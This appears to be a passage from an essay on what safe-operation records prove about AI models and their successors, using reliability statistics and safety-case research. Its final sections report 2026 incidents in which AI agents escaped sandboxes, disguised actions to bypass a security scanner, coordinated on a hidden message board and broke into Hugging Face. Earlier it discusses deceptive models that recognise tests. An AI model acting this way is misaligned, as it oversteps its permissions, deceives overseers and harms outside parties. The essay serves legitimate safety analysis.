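Another part of the argument is harder to answer. Cappelen and colleagues point out that measures to limit the damage may also make the timing of a failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage when damage grows steeply over time. If the damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year two or year eight, the average damage is 34 units, although the average year is still five.

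Safety measures can also remove the small failures people would have learned from. A filter that blocks a model's bad answers protects users, but it may leave the developer with a clean record and no idea why the model produced those answers. Developers can avoid this by recording what the filter blocks, as nuclear operators do with near misses. When Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating on its tests, it threw out the scores and published a description of how the model had cheated.

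## What a record of safe operation proves about one system

Suppose a developer runs a model on a million tasks and finds no serious failures. Engineers who certify aircraft, reactors and driverless cars have studied for decades how much confidence such a record justifies. It usually justifies less than people expect, even for a machine that never changes and cannot know it is being tested.

### The rule of three

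Let *p* be the chance that a single task ends in a serious failure. The chance of *n* safe tasks in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and the denominator is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. It takes about 3,000 safe tasks to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. The developer's million tasks therefore rule out only rates above about three in a million. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean about 30 serious failures a day.

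In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as the average driver. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

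That figure is a minimum, because even very safe cars will eventually kill someone. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test a claim about the injury rate. The worst failures are usually the rarest, so they are the hardest to rule out by testing.

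A contributor to a system safety mailing list called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can show before anyone allows mass use. Strigini (2025) explained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that judging cars already on the road in large numbers is a different and easier problem.

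By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had, or about three crashes instead of 58. These results, which nobody had when the first passengers rode in the cars, are strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers. However, the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars have caused fewer deaths.

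### The chance of another run as long

The rule of three limits the failure rate. People deciding whether to keep a system running also want to know how likely it is to fail from now on, and for that they need an assumption about which failure rates were plausible at the start. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* safe tasks is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of 2*n* safe tasks is 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the chance of 2*n* by the chance of *n* gives the chance that a system with *n* safe tasks behind it will complete *n* more:

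(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

After 1,000 safe tasks, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be safe is 50.02%. After a million, the chance of a million more is even closer to one half. More testing lengthens the safe run that people can expect, but the chance of doubling the record stays at about one half. With 95% confidence, people can expect the record to grow by only about a nineteenth, so 19 safe weeks support roughly one more safe week.

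This fits the rule of three, because a failure rate just below 3/*n* would still produce about three failures in the next *n* tasks. By the same rule, a developer would need about 300 years of equally heavy use without a failure to be 95% confident that next year's risk was below 1%.

### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the one-half result for systems that run continuously. Civil aviation requires critical equipment to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. With no other evidence, someone would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of seeing it run another billion without failure.

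Engineers also have evidence from knowing how they built the system, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. But a short test adds little to prior beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to be 50% confident that it will run for a million hours without failing. Even if the system passes the test perfectly, the observer must have been about 46% confident beforehand.

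Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average wait for the next one. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need to run the system for a long time again to be confident that it hasn't.

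A good development method helps, but the method needs its own track record. If ten products built by a method have all met their targets, someone who began with no evidence about the method should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to confirm extremely high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Engineers might achieve it, but they would not know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

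When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still thought this was true. They also corrected readers who thought their earlier work had set a fixed limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For example, cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but engineers had to worry more about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results could detect a failure. AI developers are in a similar position. They can run a model through millions of test tasks in a few days, so they may soon have enough tests but still doubt that the tests are the right ones.

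### Doubt about the assessment

Before an airliner carries passengers, its makers have to convince a regulator that an accident is extremely unlikely. Their analysis is usually right, but it might not be. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what risk a passenger takes on a newly certified model if 90% of such models have at most a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% turn out to have a one in a hundred chance:

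0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The risk is about one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times the official figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

| Change to the example | Risk on the next flight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The good models become a thousand times safer | 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence in the analysis rises from 90% to 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The bad models crash once in 10,000 flights instead of once in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

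The last row shows the value of what Strigini calls a backup claim, a separate reason to think the system would be tolerably safe even if the main analysis were wrong. For an AI developer, the main claim might be that a model won't try to escape, and the backup claim that it couldn't get out if it tried. Without a backup claim, a cautious assessor has to assume that the system will certainly fail if the analysis is wrong, so a 10% doubt about the analysis means a 10% risk of failure.

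Safe operation reduces this doubt. After 500 safe flights, the chance that the airliner is one of the bad ones falls from 10% to less than 0.1%, because a bad one would probably have crashed by then. The risk on the next flight is then about one in 135,000. However, those 500 flights carried passengers, and the chance that one of the flights would crash was almost 10%.

In real cases, nobody knows how dangerous an unsafe system would be, and learning from a safe record takes longer. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 80% confident that the risk per use is at most one in 100,000. If the assessor assumes the worst about the remaining 20%, the estimated risk falls to one in 10,000 after about 1,000 uses without an accident.

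### Extending operation in steps

Developers can limit the danger by starting small and expanding as safe experience builds up. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how fast developers can expand. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, gives the lowest confidence in safety that fits the evidence and a few stated prior beliefs. In the simplest version, the assessor states only one belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault.

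The result is a confidence horizon, the amount of further use the assessor can allow while remaining confident enough that there will be no accident. It is a multiple of the safe use so far. An assessor who starts out 92% confident that there is no dangerous fault, and wants 95% confidence of no accident, can allow five times as much further use as the system has already had. The method allows for the worst case consistent with the record. In this example, that is a fault that had about a 70% chance of causing no accident so far but will probably cause one during the further use.

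| Further use, as a multiple of safe use so far | Initial confidence needed for 95% confidence of no accident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

How much future safety an assessor can infer from a safe record depends heavily on their initial confidence. Someone who starts with a uniform prior has only even odds of seeing the system run safely for as long again. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that an assessor who starts 95% sure that there are no critical faults can expect about ten times as much further safe operation as the system has already had. The bottom row of the table shows that nearly all the confidence about the distant future has to come from what the assessor believed before the system ran.

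The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the multiple is five and the number of vehicles is fixed, two safe months support ten more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time. Total use reaches six times its present level when the time since the start has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45, so one safe year supports about 1.45 more years instead of five. If the company opens a second, identical factory after five safe years, the record supports 5.8 more years instead of 7.2.

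The drop can be much larger after a small trial. Bishop and colleagues imagine five driverless vehicles that have worked safely for two years in a restricted place, such as a mine. The horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed at five, but only ten months if the company started adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the horizon above 15 months.

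### A model released to millions at once

A popular AI model can gain users much faster than any factory can build cars. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a new model 20 tasks a day for 50 days, and none of the million tasks causes a serious failure. If the developer was 92% confident at the start, the horizon is five million tasks. If the company then releases the model to ten million people who each give it 20 tasks a day, they will reach the horizon in 36 minutes.

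If the company expanded in weekly steps instead, it could allow 5 million tasks in the first week, 30 million in the second and 180 million in the third. By the end of the third week it would have a record of 216 million safe tasks, enough to support about five days at full scale.

Expanding in steps gives the developer a chance to react to a fault while few people are using the model, though it doesn't make a faulty model less likely to fail eventually. A fault that causes one failure in every 3 million tasks would probably appear in the first week, when the developer could still stop the expansion. After an immediate full release, the same fault would cause about 67 failures on the first day. Catching the fault early is a large benefit if each failure harms one customer. If the first failure is irreversible, starting small doesn't help unless a less serious problem reveals the fault first.

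The 92% is also probably too high. Bishop and colleagues think substantial confidence that a system has no dangerous faults is plausible only for very simple systems, which excludes anything like a language model. For complex systems, they suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is below some tiny limit, but this works only while a failure rate at that limit would produce a negligible number of failures. At 200 million tasks a day, even one failure in a billion tasks means one every five days. A single accident also removes all the confidence the method has built up.

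### The assumptions behind the calculations

All these results assume that the failure rate is constant, tasks are independent, conditions of use stay the same, and somebody notices every failure. Strigini accepts that systems and their uses normally change. He still finds the calculations useful as a best case, because evidence too weak to support a claim under ideal conditions won't support it under real ones.

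Waymo's record has been hard to interpret for this reason. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports a warning from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the miles in its record therefore came from cars that differ from today's, and may be weaker evidence about the current ones. Driving conditions change too. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were controlling traffic. Nobody was hurt, but regulators called the cars an imminent hazard. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it was weak evidence about roadworks on a freeway.

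The assumption of independence is also harder to justify for AI models. If a million copies of a model read the same misleading web page and handle it well, the developer has learned little more than it would from one copy. Tasks that give a model no opportunity for a particular failure also shouldn't count as evidence that it avoids that failure. For example, a million requests for recipes don't test whether a model would copy itself out of the company's computers.

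A developer needs a longer test when some failures go unnoticed. If monitors catch a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record limits only the rate of noticed failures, *p* × *d*, so the rule of three becomes *n* = 3/(*pd*). A developer needs ten times as many tasks if its monitors catch one failure in ten, and no number of tasks is enough if they catch none.

An AI that can tell when someone is testing it could break all four assumptions, and some models already recognise tests at least some of the time. Its failure rate could be zero in tests and much higher in use, because it responds to the change in conditions. Its copies might all act on the same signal, and it might hide what they did. Doubts about the airliner shrank so quickly because a faulty aircraft cannot choose when to crash. A deceptive AI would pass every test, like the patient thief who always returns ten dollars, so even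 a million tests would leave the developer as doubtful as before.

The statistics still work reasonably well for ordinary mistakes. A model that recognises tests but is trying its best will get sums wrong at about the same rate in tests and in real use, provided the test sums resemble the real ones. A million tasks can therefore give a developer good evidence about a model's accuracy but very little about its loyalty.

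### Failures that no record can contain

An irretrievable failure would leave nobody to review the record and decide whether to keep running the AI. Every record people use for that decision is therefore free of such failures, however high the risk has been.

If 100 planets each ran an AI with a 1% chance per month of destroying its makers, people would still be alive on about 37 of them after 100 months, all with perfect safety records. About 23 of those 37 would be lost in the next 100 months. A planet with a completely safe AI would have the same record, so its people could not tell from the record alone whether their AI was safe.

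Survival may still be some evidence of safety. People who began with even odds that their AI was the safe kind could, by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, raise that probability to about 73% after surviving 100 months. Philosophers disagree, though, about how to treat such evidence, since nobody would have been alive to observe the other outcome. And if the AI was the dangerous kind, people ran a 63% risk of extinction to get this evidence.

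Developers can instead count lesser events, such as a model's attempts to get around the controls that contain it. Bishop and colleagues' stepwise method allows this, since the assessor can define a mishap as a near miss or a breach of a safety limit. The developer would then need to know how often such events lead to catastrophe, which nobody can measure from a record without catastrophes.

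## How much of that record carries over to a successor

Those calculations concern a system that stays the same, but AI developers keep replacing theirs. Suppose model A has completed a million tasks without a serious failure, and its developer wants to move all its customers to model B. If A's record counts in full for B, the developer can release B to everyone immediately, but if it counts for nothing, B starts with no operational experience.

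### Counting the old record in full or discarding it

Engineers call a product "proven in use" when they argue for its safety from a good record in earlier service. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, allows this argument only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this rule is too strict. A small change usually doesn't make a system much less reliable, though occasionally it does. The old record is therefore still relevant, if a little less so, but it is hard to work out how much less.

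Other regulators let a manufacturer argue by comparison with an existing system. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. In the United States, a new medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. French railway law requires any change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Littlewood and colleagues call the general idea "not worse than the existing system", and they found that nobody had worked out its implications mathematically. The belief that a system will be no worse in its new use can also be wrong. For example, engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, where conditions turned out to be harder on it.

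A little doubt about whether a successor is as reliable as its predecessor matters a great deal at first. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the predecessor fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the successor is no worse. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with these beliefs, there is an 11% chance that the successor fails every time.

| Failure-free tests of B | Highest expected failure rate for B |
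|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Ten tests help so much because a system that always fails would fail the first one. Further tests never bring the figure below 0.1%, because the assessor has not stated a belief that A is better than that.

Even if B is certain to be no worse than A, an assessor who treats B as another A can underestimate how often B will fail. Suppose there is an even chance that A is faultless and an even chance that it fails one task in ten. An assessor who assumes the same of B, and then sees it pass 100 tests, will expect it to fail about once in 380,000 tasks, since a system that failed one task in ten would almost never pass them all. But suppose a faulty B would fail only one task in a hundred. B is then at least as good as A in either case, but its fault is harder to detect because it causes fewer failures. A faulty B would pass all 100 tests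 37% of the time, so the expected failure rate after a pass is about one in 370.

### Reasoning about two systems at once

Conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to count part of the old record. For two systems, the assessor supplies:

- a prior confidence, θ, that a system's failure rate meets a strict engineering goal, stated for A alone or for both systems;
- a confidence, φ, that B's failure rate is no higher than A's;
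- the number of tasks each system has completed without a failure.

As with a single system, the result is then the lowest confidence in B that any set of beliefs consistent with these statements would produce.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the method to a driverless car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The car needs a failure rate below one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. They start 80% confident that it meets a stricter goal of one in 10,000 in each season. They also start 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

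With these beliefs, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replace only about 120 safe summer ones. After 200 safe summer scenarios and no winter ones, confidence that the car is safe enough in summer is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and more winter driving would add very little.

This is a fairly easy case, because the car and its software stay the same and only the season changes, for the better. The researchers leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates and retraining, for later work. The 90% is also a judgement, because their calculation doesn't convert a fall from 14% to 9% into a value for φ.

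### How a promising successor can need more testing

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a new version of a driverless car in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They want 95% confidence that its rate of fatal accidents is no higher than the average human driver's. They start 90% confident that version A is 100 times safer than the average human driver, so it must drive 69 million miles without a death to meet that target. The distance that version B must then drive depends on φ.

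| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure looks absurd because B needs two and a half times as much driving as A did, even though A has an excellent record and B is probably at least as safe. An assessor might reasonably ask why anyone should use A's record at all.

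When φ is 80%, the beliefs that produce the lowest confidence divide the probability among three possibilities, and miles driven by A and by B affect each one differently.

| Possibility | At the start | After A's 69 million miles | After B's 170 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are 100 times safer than a human driver | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| Both fall just short of the human standard | 10% | 5% | 1% |
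| A is almost perfect and B falls just short | 20% | 21% | 4% |

A's clean record is evidence against the possibility that both versions fall short, but not against the possibility that A is almost perfect and B is not, since an almost perfect A would have produced the same record. Only B's own driving can make that second possibility less likely.

The comparison with A is also slightly unfair. The assessor started out 90% confident that A was 100 times safer than a human driver, but has said only that B is probably no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding what is known about A, though they think comparing the results with and without that knowledge is informative. Someone with good independent reasons to trust B should state them so that the method can take them into account.

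A longer clean record for A can also lower confidence in B. In the same example with φ at 99%, 500 million clean miles by A would give about 99% confidence in B before B had driven at all. After 50 billion clean miles by A, that confidence would fall to 28%. A car only 100 times safer than a human driver would probably have killed someone over that distance, so A must be almost perfect. The example assumes that if A is almost perfect, B is inadequate.

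### Two meanings of "probably no worse"

Salako and colleagues point out that nothing the assessor has stated rules out a superb system A making a poor successor B more likely. They expect readers to object, and few people would seriously believe it. They found that claims of improvement that sound alike in English can support quite different conclusions, depending on the exact meaning of each claim.

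Suppose, for example, that a randomly chosen pupil from Northside beats a randomly chosen pupil from Southside at chess 95% of the time. If the Southside pupil turns out to be the national champion, the Northside pupil no longer has a 95% chance of winning. Now suppose that a course of lessons leaves 95% of pupils at least as good at chess as before, whatever their starting level. If a pupil was already a champion before the lessons, there is still a 95% chance that she is at least as good after them.

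*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses "unconditional improvement" for the stronger claim that the successor, B, is no worse than its predecessor, A, with probability φ, whatever A's true failure rate. Under this claim, the paradoxes disappear, and more safe operation by A never lowers confidence in B. But if A's clean record grows forever and nobody tests B, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches φ and goes no higher.

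B's own tests have to supply the rest. If the engineering goal is much stricter than the required failure rate *p*, and B completes *n* tasks without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in B is about

φ / (φ + (1 − φ) × e^(−*np*))

Suppose a developer wants 99% confidence that B fails seriously less than once in a million tasks, and A has an unlimited clean record.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Safe tasks B must still complete |
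|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 million |
| 90% | 2.4 million |
| 95% | 1.7 million |
| 99% | None |

By the rule of three, someone who knew nothing about A would need 3 million safe tasks to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. A perfect predecessor therefore greatly reduces the testing B needs only if φ is already very high.

### What could justify a value for φ

Salako and colleagues recommend basing φ on how similar past changes turned out. They describe several situations in which engineers might claim that B is no worse, including these four.

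| Change from A to B | Why B should be no worse | Why it might be worse anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers add an independent safety monitor | B should fail only where A would also have failed | The addition occasionally causes failures of its own |
| Engineers remove known faults | Those failures should stop | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| A team builds a replacement to the same specification by better methods | Better methods usually give better products | B may be an unusually poor product, or A an unusually good one |
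| The same product moves to an easier setting | It should meet fewer difficult situations | People may have misjudged what makes a setting difficult |

The safety monitor gives the best reason for a high φ, and it has a close counterpart in AI. If a developer keeps the same model and adds a program that can only block dangerous actions, the combined system should be dangerous in fewer situations than the model was alone. A newly trained model is more like the replacement built by a better team. Its developer may have better methods, but retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere, so it may fail in situations its predecessor handled safely.

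Even the comparison with a replacement no longer holds when the successor has new abilities, because the specification has changed. When A could not do a task, it usually gave up or produced something useless, which rarely hurt anyone. If A could not break into computers, for example, its record contains no break-ins. To be no worse, B would have to match that record through good behaviour or good controls, which A's use never tested. The developer could therefore be quite sure that B was no worse at familiar tasks but have no basis for a high φ on the new ones.

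A small share of new tasks can account for most of the risk. Suppose 95% of B's tasks are familiar and go seriously wrong once in ten million, while the other 5% are new and go seriously wrong once in 10,000. B's overall rate of serious failure is then about one in 200,000 tasks, and 98% of those failures come from the new tasks. Even if A's record perfectly predicted how B would do on familiar tasks, it would leave out almost all of the risk.

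A developer can use its earlier releases to make a first estimate of φ. If ten successors in a row had been no worse than the models they replaced, Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for development methods would put φ for the next one at about 92%. But this estimate applies only if those ten releases resemble the next one. A record of small upgrades within one capability regime supports an estimate for another small upgrade, but an estimate for a capability jump has to come from earlier jumps, and there may have been only one or two.

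How much of the record carries over also depends on why the system was changed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that engineers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer. AI developers train most new models partly to be more capable. Anthropic, for example, judged Mythos Preview to be better aligned than its earlier models but slightly riskier overall.

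Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had assigned a value to φ in practice. They suggest 50% as a cautious value when programmers are only fixing bugs, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. At that value, even an endless clean record for A would leave confidence in B at no more than 50% until B had a record of its own.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same kind of comparison. Developers who sign it can publish less about a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A reference article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that such a model can be exempt from independent outside evaluation, and that the comparison rests on benchmark scores and features such as the model's architecture. Requiring comparable scores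 is a sensible limit, since it should exclude a far more capable successor. It would help less with a model that had similar scores but failed in new ways.

The usefulness of A's record also depends on how detailed it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when a driverless car should intervene to avoid danger. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without showing whether the software braked for nothing or missed a real hazard. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such vague records when they try to use them cautiously. An AI developer that records only whether each task succeeded would have the same problem, and could not tell whether B was failing in the same ways as A or in new ones.

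### Confidence in frontier safety cases

Developers increasingly present claims like these in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on them in 2024.

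A common argument for a model's safety is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm (an inability argument). If the model has that ability, its developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop it from doing harm (a control argument) or that it would not misuse the ability (a trustworthiness argument). An inability argument can carry over to a successor that is no more capable, but it fails once a successor gains the ability to do serious harm. The developer then needs a control or trustworthiness argument, which the earlier model's record may do nothing to support.

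Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyberattacks. They examined a small part of the argument, with only seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. They expect this to be very hard to reach, especially where people have to judge uncertain future events, and harder still for a complete safety case.

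If one of the seven components were the claim that B is no worse than A, and a developer were 90% confident of it, confidence in the whole would fall to about 86%. More evidence for the other six could never raise it above 90%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that a different structure might give higher confidence, such as several separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments were each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both were unsound would be only 1%, but a single unexpected ability might undermine both.

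They also point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards that specify how much assurance car and aircraft makers need for a given risk, so each developer has to decide for itself. In their experience, putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but the attempt can improve a safety case by showing where the largest doubts are.

Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that much of the work on frontier AI argues a finished model is safe to release because its developer has not found a problem. In other industries, engineers build a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement. They observe that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. A design decision can carry over to a successor even when a test result does not. For example, if A was safe because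 it had no access to the open internet, B can have the same restriction, but if the only evidence was that A passed its tests, B needs its own tests that cover its new abilities.

The strictest approach is to let a safety claim lapse whenever the system changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach in a safety case for an imaginary robot maker that uses an AI model to write code. The claim holds only for one version of the model, with specified surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the company has to check the system again, and until it passes, the model can propose code but cannot add it to the product. The claim was meant to last three months, which is longer than any of Anthropic's leading models lasted in 2026 before a stronger successor replaced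 it.

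## What the first use of new AI models revealed in 2026

Developers find out how well an old model's record predicts its successor's behavior only when people start using the successor. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of what happened when people began using their new models. These events are poor evidence about irreversible failures, because nobody died in them, but they are better evidence about how long developers take to notice a new kind of failure and how well their fixes hold up.

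### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July account of its model for very long tasks describes what failed and how the company fixed it. The model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI then let a limited number of staff use it while monitoring what it did.

One task was a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have blocked the upload. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and used it to publish the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

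Earlier models had a clean record on this task because they gave up when they hit the same barrier, so OpenAI could not infer from that record how a more persistent model would treat the barrier.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised its actions and tried again. It told the user that it was bypassing the scanner.

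OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved better in real use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which it had been bad at.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole run, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

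OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish the catch rate or the number of replays or misses. One command the safeguards missed would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran.

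The missing numbers matter because a small set of cases would be weak evidence. If OpenAI had replayed 30 serious cases and the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in ten, by the rule of three. The model also may not have repeated its misbehaviour in every replay, and OpenAI already knew about every case. The better evidence is that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, though it did not say how much work the model did in that time.

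### What each side can take from the July case

This case reasonably supports the view that experience builds up from one model to the next. Limited use exposed the failures while few people had access, and OpenAI used what it learned. But OpenAI built the test for unauthorised publishing only after the model had published something and other people had copied it. Building a test after the failure does little harm when the failure involves a programming contest, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns failures that nobody would survive.

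The model also stole hastily, and staff could read what it was doing because its output openly described it. They learned nothing about how to catch a model that waits for a better opportunity or hides its reasoning.

This model could do original mathematics, so a developer might want to use it for safety research. But it lost track of its instructions in long runs and treated restrictions as obstacles, which is a problem for anyone counting on handing that research over to AI.

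Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the account, but objects that most of the new measures catch the model's attempts to get round restrictions without making those attempts less likely. He thinks iteration works if developers use it to fix the underlying problem, but is a "time bomb" if they keep patching symptoms. The memory training does address one cause, but forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because a model that disguises its actions from a scanner is still using information about the scanner.

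### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's new safeguards for long-running models had seemed to work, but the company deliberately left them off for this test, where the models were most dangerous, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

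OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May. The company had put many agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) in sandboxes without internet access or any approved way to contact one another. On 12 May, one agent left a note on a shared internal service asking the others for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became a message board. By the end of the month, agents had also reached the internet, and they shared the method.

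A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents crashed the service by overloading it. Security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. The leaders of that work did not realise what the board was or why it mattered, and they let the hacking tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters.

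OpenAI had about seven weeks of operational experience with the message board before anyone acted on it. The NEA's experts found the same weakness at nuclear plants, where someone had often already learned the lesson but it had not reached the people who needed it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out an independent investigation with Redwood Research (METR, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

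OpenAI names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a high score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The test encouraged the persistence, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When OpenAI reviewed its records with better monitoring, it found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. These warning signs were in its files before the break-in, but OpenAI improved its monitors to look for such behaviour only after it learned what had happened.

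The incident is also relevant to Carlsmith's suggestion that stopping AI agents from coordinating could delay or prevent a joint takeover. OpenAI tried to keep these agents apart, but they still found each other, divided up the work and sometimes dropped their own tasks to help the group. Their coordination was imperfect, as some ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. Still, any plan that relies on many AI systems to keep each other in check has to account for how easily these agents accepted goals from other agents.

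### What other developers found when they looked

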